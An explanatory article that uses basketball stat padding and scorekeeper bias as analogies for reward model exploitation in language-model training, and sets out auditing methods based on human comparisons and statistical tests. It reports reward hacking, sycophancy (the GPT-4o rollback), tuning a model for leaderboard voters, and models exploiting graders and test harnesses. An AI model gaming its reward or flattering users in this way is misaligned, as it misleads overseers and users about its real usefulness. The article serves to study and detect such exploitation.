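# Detecting Reward Model Exploitation with Methods from Sports Analytics on Stat Padding

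## What reward exploitation and stat padding have in common

Reward model exploitation occurs when a language model in training earns higher scores from a reward model without becoming more useful to the people who read its answers. It is a form of reward hacking, which means improving on a measured objective without achieving the intended one. The reward model is a second model that developers train on human preferences so that it can score answers no person has looked at. Because its scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgement, training can raise them through features that readers would not miss if they were removed, such as extra length, a confident tone or agreement with the user's existing beliefs.

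Basketball's version of reward exploitation is stat padding, in which a player collects personal statistics in ways that do nothing for the team. Analysts have built methods for distinguishing the credit a player receives from the player's contribution. An auditor checking whether a language model has really improved has a similar problem, with a reward in place of the statistics. How much the basketball methods can help depends on how the scores are produced in each setting.

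### From comparisons to a score

Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they collect preferences instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book on the technique, describes this data as a proxy for a goal that is hard to state exactly. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the same subject, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says that the colour comes from light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the answer about scattering.

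The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns a whole answer into a single number, the reward r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links those numbers to people's choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with rewards rA and rB, the predicted chance that a judge prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rB − rA)))

If A and B have equal rewards, B's predicted chance of winning is 50%. If B's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The difference rB − rA is the log-odds of B winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding ten to every reward wouldn't change them, and a reward of 1.8 has meaning only in comparison with another reward.

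Training fits the reward model to the annotators' choices by minimizing the average loss over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. If the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer the annotator preferred and 0.5 to the rejected one, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards are swapped, the probability drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

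Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions. Preferences must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A single number for each response must determine preferences, and only the difference between two responses' numbers may affect the predicted chance that one is preferred. Comparisons must also be independent of one another and of who the annotator is. Real preference data often violate these assumptions. The single number may be the most troublesome assumption here because, as *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course points out, it has to combine helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

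An invented example shows how this leaves room for exploitation. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two answers 60% of the time, because the longer answer more often contains a step that the shorter one leaves out. If the reward model learns only about length from these pairs, the best-fitting rewards are higher for the longer answer by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Lengthening an answer by restating the question then raises its reward as much as adding the missing step does.

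### Training against the score

The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for producing outputs. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

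The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers, and β sets the weight given to drift. A developer can also use a reward model to steer outputs without further training, by generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Even this mild procedure favours answers that the reward model overrates.

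At first, usefulness and reward tend to rise together, because clearer and more accurate answers also score better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why they later diverge. Strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. There the reward depends mostly on surface traits that used to accompany quality, such as verbosity and deferential formatting. The survey calls these traits "survivor features" because they survive the compression of many human criteria into one number. They are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts the policy towards them. Training past the point where the real outcome stops improving is called overoptimisation, and researchers have measured quality peaking and then falling while the reward keeps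 rising.

Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on examples held back from training. An overoptimised policy has become better at earning reward on held-back prompts too, so the usual machine learning check of testing on fresh prompts will not expose the problem if the same reward model is used for scoring.

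The problem appeared publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, then rolled it back three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's postmortem, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks. Expert testers reported that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Users in A/B tests, in which different people receive different versions, had preferred the update. Human preferences gathered in a hurry can therefore miss the same flaws as the reward, which is a problem for an auditor who relies on them.

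*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating models, lists exploiting learned rewards separately from exploiting test suites. Exploiting a learned reward means producing answers that a statistical model of human preference overrates, rather than getting past a fixed check that somebody wrote.

### The basketball terms

Each team has five players on court at a time, called a lineup, and coaches change the lineup by substitution throughout the game. According to FIBA's *Statisticians' Manual* (2024), the international federation's guide for people who keep the statistics, a possession starts when a team gains control of the ball and ends when the opponents gain control. Since the teams alternate possessions, they finish with nearly the same number, and the winner is the team that scores more points from them. Kubatko's *A Starting Point for Analyzing Basketball Statistics* puts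 this near-equality at the centre of basketball analysis.

A shot in open play is worth two or three points, and a free throw is worth one. A player gets a rebound by gaining control of the ball after a missed shot. The rebound is defensive if the other team missed and offensive if the player's own team did, in which case the possession continues. An assist is a pass that leads directly to a teammate scoring. Tallies like these are counting statistics, since each credits an event to one player, and the box score is the table of them compiled after a game. A player who reaches ten or more in three of five categories (points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocked shots) has a triple-double.

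A box-score total is a poor guide to a player's worth. FIBA's recommended efficiency rating adds points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks, then subtracts missed shots, missed free throws and turnovers, each with a weight of one. In *WINSCORE Revisited*, Carta and Favero (2026) argue that another equal-weight index may fail to capture a player's real contribution to winning. The scoring margin, a team's points minus its opponents', is much closer to what the team wants. Plus-minus is that margin counted only while a given player is on court. However, a less skilled player who often shares the court with a better one gets a good plus-minus from the better player's work, as Terner and Franks (2020) explain in their review of the field, *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball*.

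### A rebound the league took back

On 5 March 2023 the Milwaukee Bucks were about to beat the Washington Wizards, and their forward Giannis Antetokounmpo had 23 points and 13 assists. With about nine seconds left he caught a Washington miss for his ninth rebound, one short of a triple-double. He ran the ball to the other end, hesitated near the basket, threw it into the bottom of the rim and caught it. The arena's statisticians credited him with a missed shot and a tenth rebound. The league removed both the next day, the Associated Press reported in *Giannis' triple-double taken away by the NBA in stat review* (2023). Under league rules, CBS Sports explained in *Bucks' Giannis Antetokounmpo has triple-double revoked by NBA*, a shot counts as an attempt only if the player takes it "with intent to score a field-goal". His throw therefore didn't count as a missed shot, and catching it didn't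 count as a rebound.

An offensive rebound is normally valuable because it saves a possession that the miss had put at risk. Here the Bucks had the ball both before the throw and after it, so the rebound only undid a risk that Antetokounmpo had created himself. The play changed nothing but his statistics, and it improved one while worsening another. When the league erased it, his season rebounding average fell from 11.94 to 11.92, but his shooting percentage rose from .538 to .539. FIBA's efficiency rating would have given the play zero, adding one for the rebound and subtracting one for the miss. The play made sense only under a scoring rule that counts rebounds up to ten and ignores misses.

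It also did the team no obvious harm. Sky Sports' *Giannis Antetokounmpo creates own rebound to complete triple double* quotes Antetokounmpo as saying afterwards that he had thought about scoring but felt it was best to keep the ball. Milwaukee won 117–111, and a basket might have stretched the margin to eight but would not have changed the winner.

Padding is behaviour that raises a score without improving the outcome the score stands for. The outcome does not have to get worse. Some researchers use a narrower definition, and Wang and colleagues cite a formal one under which reward hacking begins only when optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. The wider definition is more practical for an audit, because a reward that rises while usefulness stays flat is no longer evidence of progress.

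### What corresponds to what

| Basketball | Preference training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Box score | Reward | A box score has many columns; a reward is one number |
| Scorekeeper | Reward model | A scorekeeper applies written rules; a reward model generalises from past choices |
| Player | Policy, or one feature of its outputs | The right match depends on the question |
| Lineup | Features present together in an output | A lineup has five members; an output can have any number of features |
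| Scoring margin | Outcome measure | The margin is on the scoreboard; someone has to collect the outcome |

The main difference is how much it costs to learn the result. Basketball leagues already record the margin of every game, but an auditor must pay to collect outcome measures, which are evidence of real value gathered outside the reward model. Examples include comparisons by people who do not know which model wrote which answer, and counts of completed tasks. An auditor can get millions of rewards for almost no money but only small, expensive batches of outcomes, so any basketball method that relies on thousands of recorded margins faces a shortage of outcome data.

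An auditor can treat either the policy or a feature of an answer as the player. The policy is the player when the auditor wants to know whether a whole model has gained reward without becoming more useful. To find out which part of an answer earned the reward, the auditor instead treats each feature, such as a bulleted summary or an opening compliment, as a player, and the features that appear together in the answer as a lineup.

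The NBA also had a definition of a shot, so its reviewers could check the throw against it and strike out the rebound. No rule defines when a reward model's score of 1.8 is legitimate, so an auditor who suspects padding has to use outcomes to show it.

### Other reasons for a higher score

A higher score may reflect a better model. In preference training, people usually suspect that longer answers have inflated the score, but Lambert notes that average users prefer longer, more complete answers and find them more trustworthy. Some of the extra length is surely useful. Basketball has the same ambiguity. Fox Sports, in *Giannis loses triple-double amid stat padding talk*, observes that the line between padding and playing hard can be fine, and mentions Russell Westbrook and Nikola Jokić, who often record triple-doubles and whom critics have accused of padding. Nobody can settle such an accusation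 from the rebounds alone, because in a real improvement the outcome rises along with the score.

Motive is a poor guide to identifying stat padding in basketball, and a worse one to identifying reward exploitation by a policy. Players often know exactly how many rebounds they need, since teams receive statistics sheets at every time-out. A policy can exploit a reward model without such knowledge, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not anything in the model represents the reward. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar point in its November 2025 guidance on models that cheat in evaluations. It says the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent.

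Luck can raise a score too. Terner and Franks describe discrimination, the extent to which a statistic reflects true differences between players rather than chance. A mean reward over a few dozen prompts can rise because the prompts happened to suit the model or because a few sampled answers came out well. Choosing the best-scoring of twenty checkpoints makes this worse, since the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Testing again with new prompts and new samples will shrink a gain that came from luck but not one that came from padding, because a padding policy earns its extra reward every time.

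An error by the scorer is different again, because it can occur without any change in behaviour. Under FIBA's manual, statisticians must decide whether a player controlled the ball for a split second before a foul, and some of those decisions will be wrong. A reward model will likewise give wrong scores to some answers from any policy, including one that has never trained against it. Padding requires behaviour to have shifted towards what earns credit. Padding and scoring errors often occur together, as in Milwaukee, where a deliberate act succeeded for a day because the statisticians at the arena accepted it. Twenty years earlier Ricky Davis of Cleveland, also one rebound short, shot at the wrong basket near the end of a game with a 25-point gap. He was trying to pad just as plainly, but a stricter crew refused him the rebound and his total stayed at nine.

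### An invented audit

A hypothetical example illustrates the methods. A developer trains a policy against a reward model and saves two copies, checkpoint A and, after more training, checkpoint B. Mean reward is 1.0 for A and 1.8 for B. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this gap of 0.8 into a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69, so the reward model predicts that people who compare the checkpoints' answers will prefer B's about 69% of the time.

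That figure is a simplification because it assumes every pair of answers has the average reward gap. The formula's curve flattens at both ends, so a huge lead on one prompt cannot make up for a modest deficit on several others. If one model in a different pair led by 4.0 on half the prompts and trailed by 2.4 on the rest, its mean lead would again be 0.8, but its predicted win rate would be only about 53%. An auditor who has the rewards for each prompt should put each gap through the formula and average the resulting win probabilities.

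The percentage is also reliable only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers it gives a 69% chance of winning do win 69% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration in reward models and found that it correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy on a benchmark. A reward model can therefore be good at picking the better answer and still be wrong about how often people will agree. If B wins less than 69% of blind comparisons, possible reasons include padding and an overconfident reward model.

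## Choosing an outcome measure and testing the reward against it

In the invented audit, the reward model predicts that people will prefer checkpoint B's answers to checkpoint A's 69% of the time. The outcome measure for testing this prediction could be blind human comparisons, task success, or the scores of a stronger reward model that was not used in training. These measures differ in cost and noise, and some can be padded in the same way as the reward.

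### People, tasks and held-out reward models

Blind human comparisons are the most direct test, because the reward is a prediction of human preferences. But they are expensive, and they are noisy because readers often disagree about two answers of similar quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided human labels in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because small differences in preference take many labels to measure, and they needed to repeat the measurement many times.

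People can also like the same superficial features that the reward model overrates. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in its A/B tests. In the same month, Meta launched Llama 4 with second place on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. According to Lambert, the entry was a variant tuned for the site's voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The public version later ranked far down the leaderboard. Hiding the models' names didn't prevent this, because voters could still see the style of each answer. Expert raters may be a better safeguard, since expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update.

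Task success measures whether an answer works, such as whether code passes its tests or a maths solution reaches the right number. Once somebody has written the tests, each check takes almost no effort, and opening with a compliment doesn't make a wrong answer pass. But the tests may have flaws, and Lambert notes that models now exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. Task success also covers only part of what people want from an assistant. Preference training can improve a model's chat answers while making it worse at maths and coding, so a fall in task success shows a real loss but doesn't prove that the chat gains are fake. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, faced this trade-off and chose a checkpoint with higher maths, code and reasoning scores over others that did better on chat benchmarks judged by language models.

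A held-out reward model can score every answer cheaply, but it may overrate the same things as the reward model under test. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half, trained a policy against one of the two models and scored it with both. A gap between the scores would reveal a flaw that came from chance patterns in one half of the data, but not a preference for longer answers that all the annotators shared, because both models would have learned it.

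A reward model from a different source is therefore a better check. *PoEM* (2026) measured how well other reward models could account for the variation in one 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores among answers to the same prompt. Five smaller models from the same family, with the same preference data, accounted for 87% of the variation, while nine models from other groups accounted for 55%. Some of this overlap is agreement about which answers are good, and the figures come from only one target model, but the difference is large. Preferably, the held-out model should also be unrelated to the policy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy scores about 0.1 standard deviations higher when the reward model is related to it.

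| Outcome measure | Cost | Noise | Openness to the same exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind human comparisons | High | High | Considerable if raters are hurried or inexpert |
| Task success | Low once the tests exist | Low for each check | Low for style, but models can exploit weak tests |
| Held-out reward model | Very low | Very low | High if it shares data or ancestry with the reward model under test |

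For a chat model, human comparisons should usually be the main outcome measure, with task success as a second measure on prompts that have a checkable answer. The held-out reward model is most useful for screening, since it can score thousands of answers to find the ones worth sending to people. The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor could easily try several and report whichever makes the checkpoint look best or worst.

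### The 2022 experiment with a gold reward model

Researchers had often seen policies get worse under heavy training against a reward model, but human labels were too expensive for them to measure the effect carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

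They optimised both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. With both methods the gold reward rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constants α and β describe the initial rise and the later decline, and their values depend on the method and the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5.

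For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the divergence is about 6. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10, and the formula still held. They have less confidence in the reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

With larger proxies, the gold reward was higher and declined more gently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many fresh comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so an auditor can't use a universal divergence limit to declare a policy safe. In this experiment, the usual penalty on divergence had about the same effect on the gold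 reward as stopping the run early.

Part of the shortfall is due to chance. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Answers with high proxy rewards will then include some that are good and some whose noise happened to be favourable. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, on average half of any proxy gain is a gain in gold reward. Under this model, however, the gold reward would never fall as the proxy reward rose. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In those answers, features such as length no longer indicate quality.

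The synthetic set-up leaves out labelling errors, because the gold model defined quality and any policy it scored highly was good by definition. Real annotators sometimes choose answers that only appear to give them what they want, and a policy can exploit that as well. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. They also warn that the results may not apply to real settings because reward models' scores are correlated with one another, and that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. The experiment is good evidence that an outcome can peak while the reward keeps rising, but an auditor cannot use its curves to locate the peak for another policy.

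Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. That curve explained 99.2% of the variation in their main test, against 57.1% for a straight line in M, although plain log M did almost as well at 99.0%. If gains were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%. More preference data therefore helps, but it doesn't allow much harder optimisation. The pattern also held when simulated annotator noise flipped about a third of the labels. Like the original, this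 experiment involved no human preferences, and it did not train any policies by reinforcement learning.

Wang, Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning with two gold reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off instead of falling, so an auditor who waited for it to fall would have missed this gap entirely.

### Why a reward model's benchmark score is not enough

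Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's score on a public benchmark predicts the quality of the policy trained with it, so a good score is only a limited defense of checkpoint B. These benchmarks count how often a reward model scores a good answer above a bad answer to the same prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2025) says the best test would be to train a policy with the reward model and examine that policy. Doing this routinely is too expensive, so benchmarks serve as a cheaper substitute.

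*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings of the policies after reinforcement learning. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37.

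Benchmark scores predict outcomes better when a reward model only has to pick from a few answers than when it is used to train a policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers, and their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 of the reward models. In that test, the benchmark could identify poor reward models, but among the decent ones a higher score made little difference. Some high scorers produced bad policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

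Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked into what makes a benchmark uninformative. They worked with maths problems, so that the outcome measure could be whether the answer was correct, and tested 14 publicly available reward models. For each one they fitted a curve g to the proxy reward and a curve f to the true outcome as best-of-n sampling got more intense, and calculated

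γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

A γ of zero means the proxy and the outcome rise and fall together. Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimisation, but it measures disagreement in either direction, since a proxy that understates the true gain also gets a positive γ. γ predicted the results of actual reinforcement learning fairly well, accounting for over 70% of the variation between reward models. But measuring it for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model calls, so they looked for a benchmark that would track γ with fewer calls.

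They tried 16 designs. The worst paired a human-written solution with a wrong one from GPT-4, much as an established benchmark did, and its scores explained 3% of the variation in γ for one of their two policies. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while machine-written versions of them averaged 407. A reward model could therefore get many pairs right by recognising a style without checking any maths. The best design compared three correct and three incorrect answers, all from a random mixture of models, and its scores explained 94%.

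However, the benchmarks that tracked γ most closely were not the best at predicting how policies performed after reinforcement learning. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ and 74% of the variation in the trained policies' performance, while another explained over 83% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They recommend using γ to check benchmarks instead of designing benchmarks to match it. Their policies and reward models were fairly small, and they tried only two optimisation methods.

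Even with a better benchmark, the reward model's benchmark score would be weak evidence of how well it judges checkpoint B's answers. Benchmark answers come from other models, whereas B was trained at length to score highly with this particular reward model. The auditor therefore has to test the reward on B's own answers.

### Four tests for a statistic

Sports analysts have a similar difficulty, since they have dozens of statistics and no agreed way to decide which to trust. In *Meta-Analytics*, Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016) proposed three tests, each designed to identify which differences matter, and applied them to 70 NBA statistics and 40 NHL statistics.

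Discrimination is the share of the differences between players in one season that chance cannot explain:

discrimination = 1 − (chance variance) / (variance between players)

To estimate the chance variance, they drew games at random from a team's season, allowing repeats, until they had a new season of the same length. They recalculated every player's statistics for that new season, repeated the process many times and measured how much the statistics varied.

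Three-point percentage did worst, with chance accounting for over half of the variation between players in a season. For example, suppose every player takes 300 three-point shots a year and players' true success rates are spread around 36% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Luck alone gives a 36% shooter's yearly percentage a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Squaring these gives variances of about 7.7 for luck and 6.25 for skill, so luck makes up 55% of the total and discrimination is 0.45. Franks and colleagues improved the statistic by pulling each season's percentage towards the player's career average, which removes some of the luck.

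Stability concerns how much a player's figure changes from season to season after removing chance:

stability = 1 − (variance within a player across seasons − chance variance) / (total variance − chance variance)

A statistic can pass one of these tests and do badly on the other. Free-throw percentage doesn't separate players well within a season, but it is very stable over time, because teammates and tactics have no effect on a free throw.

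Independence is the share of a statistic's variation that the other statistics fail to explain:

independence = 1 − R²

where R² is the share they do explain. Steals had one of the highest values in basketball, about 0.40, even with all 69 other statistics in the comparison.

Hockey's version of plus-minus, which counts goals, had low discrimination because goals are so rare that a few lucky ones can change a player's figure considerably. Hockey analysts therefore tend to use shot attempts, which are much more common but one step further from winning. An auditor has the same choice between human comparisons, which like goals are close to what matters but scarce, and rewards, which like shot attempts are plentiful but less direct.

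Franks and colleagues warn that none of the three tests checks whether a statistic has anything to do with the sport. The zip code of an athlete's birthplace would pass all three, because it differs between players with no element of chance, never changes, and isn't predicted by any other statistic. They suggest a fourth test for relevance, which could either describe what the statistic means or measure how well it predicts an outcome such as wins.

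Davis, Bransen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Sports Analytics Models*, describe analysts who test a new indicator's relevance by correlating it with established ones such as goals or market value. They object that an indicator which reproduces the existing ranking adds nothing, and that the established figures have flaws, such as the commercial appeal included in a footballer's market value. They prefer to relate the indicator to winning, and some analysts test whether it predicts future matches. Predicting new human choices is likewise stronger evidence for a reward model than agreeing with another reward model.

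### Applying the tests to a reward model

To measure a reward's discrimination, the auditor treats policies as players and prompts as games. The auditor estimates the chance variance by repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement and recalculating each policy's mean reward. Scoring takes little compute, so the auditor can use thousands of prompts, and discrimination will usually be close to 1. The policies compared need to be similar, though, because a reward model may easily separate a strong policy from a weak one and still be unable to rank checkpoints from the same training run. Franks and colleagues point out a similar problem with rebounds, which separate players well across the whole league, largely because tall players get more of them, but less well among centres alone.

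Testing stability requires several sets of prompts, perhaps from different months or groups of users, in place of seasons. If a checkpoint leads on one set and trails on another, its overall lead depends on the mix of prompts. Results can also change during training, so a reward that looks trustworthy early in a run needs testing again later. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, altered a reward model in controlled ways and forecast how each change would affect the gap between proxy and gold reward. Their forecast ranked the changes almost correctly over the first 30 training steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

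To measure independence, the auditor can check how much of the reward simple features such as length explain, and then how much other reward models explain. The figures from *PoEM* correspond to an independence of about 0.13 from models of the same family and 0.45 from models outside it. It is a bad sign if length alone explains most of the reward. But high independence does not show that a reward model is good, because one that gave extra points for semicolons would also add information that no other measure contains.

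Like the zip code, a padding policy can do well on all three tests. Suppose checkpoint B has learned to end every answer with a reassuring sentence that the reward model overrates. The extra reward separates B from A, recurs on every set of prompts and may not show up in other reward models' scores.

Only the relevance test uses outcomes. The auditor can group pairs of answers by their difference in reward and check whether raters prefer the higher-scoring answer as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The answers should come from the checkpoint under suspicion, because a reward model may predict preferences well among one checkpoint's answers and badly among another's.

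### The audit's human comparisons

The auditor in the invented example gives raters 1,000 pairs of answers, one from each checkpoint, on new prompts and in random order. The raters prefer B in 520 of them, or 52%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) = 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 48.9% and 55.1%. The predicted 69% is far outside that range. Working out the prediction prompt by prompt might bring it down somewhat, but anything above about 55% would still be too high. In log-odds, a 52% win rate is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, which is a tenth of the 0.8 that B gained in reward.

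The margin assumes that the comparisons are independent. If a few raters made most of the comparisons, or many pairs came from the same prompt, the true margin is wider. Using each prompt once and spreading the pairs over many raters limits this problem.

The auditor didn't need 1,000 comparisons to find the discrepancy. The number required to tell a true win rate p₁ from a claimed rate p₀ is approximately

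n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With a claimed rate of 0.69 and a true rate of 0.52, the numerator is about 1.76 and the denominator is 0.0289, so n is about 60. A few raters could show in an afternoon that the reward model's prediction was wrong.

Finding out whether B is any better than A takes many more comparisons. With p₀ at 0.50 and p₁ at 0.52, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is only 0.0004, so n rises to about 4,900. If B's true win rate is 52%, a study of 1,000 comparisons has only about a one in four chance of detecting the improvement. The developer can therefore reject the claimed 69% now, but would need nearly five times as many comparisons for a reasonable chance of confirming a two-point advantage.

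## Separating the scorer's bias from the policy's behaviour

Raters in the hypothetical audit preferred checkpoint B in 52% of comparisons, although the reward model had predicted 69%. The difference may come from a flaw specific to this reward model, or from something in B's answers that most reward models overrate. Replacing the reward model would fix the first problem, but it would do little about the second if the new model overrates the same thing.

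NBA analysts have a similar problem, because the home team hires the people who keep the statistics. A player with many assists may be a good passer, or may have a home scorekeeper who credits assists generously.

### Twenty-three assists in Vancouver

On 5 January 1997, Los Angeles Lakers guard Nick Van Exel finished a game in Vancouver with 23 assists, the highest total in Land of Basketball's *Nick Van Exel Career High in Assists and His Top 50 Games*. That was one short of Magic Johnson's Lakers record, according to theScore's *How much does scorekeeper bias affect NBA box scores?*. The Vancouver scorekeeper had inflated the total on purpose. In remarks quoted by Clipperholics (2009), he said that he disagreed with the manipulation of statistics he took part in, and that he was also a Lakers fan. Whenever Van Exel was anywhere near a teammate who scored, the scorekeeper found a way to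 call it an assist. He expected somebody to bring it up afterwards, but the box score still stands.

For *An Unnecessary Breakdown of Van Exel's Fudged 23 Assists (UPDATED)*, Lacis (2016) watched every Lakers basket on film. The NBA's manual allows an assist only if the player who scores shows an "immediate reaction to the basket" after the pass. On one of Van Exel's assists, the 18-year-old Kobe Bryant held the ball for six seconds and dribbled seven times before scoring. On three others, Shaquille O'Neal caught the pass, gathered himself and dribbled at least twice. Lacis found no pass that could have been the 23rd assist. He rejected six of the 23 and called two more arguable, which leaves Van Exel with 15 to 17. Even 17 would have been among his best career totals.

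The scorekeeper invented all of the extra assists, so Van Exel had not padded his statistics. The usual check for scorekeeper bias compares a team's home and away statistics, and it would have missed this scorekeeper, who favoured a visiting player for one night.

The same scorekeeper, whom Defector's *We Tracked A Night's Worth Of NBA Assists* names as Alex Rucker, has since described a more ordinary kind of favouritism. In Sports Illustrated's *Former NBA Scorekeeper Makes Shocking Admission*, he recalls a training session at which scorekeepers watched a clip of John Stockton passing to a player who dribbled, faked twice and made a difficult shot. Rucker thought the pass was not an assist, but most of the others thought it obviously was because Stockton had made it.

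### Measuring generosity and bias

The Van Exel game prompted Matthew van Bommel to study scorekeepers systematically. Van Bommel and Bornn (2016), in *Adjusting for Scorekeeper Bias in NBA Box Scores*, distinguish a scorekeeper's generosity, which is how freely the scorekeeper gives credit to both teams, from bias, which is the extra credit that goes to the home team. Their first model is a regression on the 2015–16 season. For each team in each game it predicts the assist ratio, which is the team's assists divided by its made baskets:

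assist ratio = baseline + home + team + opponent + generosity + bias

The home term is the same for every team and captures any league-wide advantage of playing at home. The team and opponent terms account for teams that pass a lot and defences that give up many assisted baskets. The generosity term applies to both teams in an arena, and the bias term applies only to the home team.

The regression can separate these terms because teams play in different arenas. Suppose visitors to one arena get assists on 55% of their baskets there and 60% elsewhere, against similar defences. The scorekeeper's generosity is then about −5 percentage points. If the home team gets assists on 50% of its baskets in that arena and 58% on the road, low generosity accounts for five points of the eight-point drop. Leaving aside the league-wide home term, the other three points are bias against the scorekeeper's own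 team. The model estimated that Utah's scorekeeper had such a bias, and was much more likely to give assists to visitors than to the Jazz.

The model explained only 28% of the variation in assist ratios. A more basic flaw is that a team may pass differently in front of its own crowd, and the regression would count that change in play as scorekeeper bias.

Van Bommel and Bornn therefore built a second model using data from tracking cameras, which record where the players and ball are 25 times a second. They collected 82,493 potential assists, meaning passes after which the receiver scored within seven seconds without losing the ball or passing it on. Scorekeepers had recorded 54,111 of these (65.6%) as assists. The model used logistic regression to predict the log-odds that a pass would be recorded as an assist. It kept the terms from the first model and added the passer's identity and position,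 and the context of the play: how long the receiver held the ball, how many times he dribbled, how far he moved, how far the pass travelled, how close the defenders were, and where on the court the pass began and ended.

They tested this model and three simpler versions on passes that they had held back from the fitting:

| Model | Passes misclassified |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for every pass | 34.4% |
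| Scorekeeper terms without context | 34.4% |
| Context without scorekeeper terms | 7.0% |
| Context and scorekeeper terms | 6.6% |

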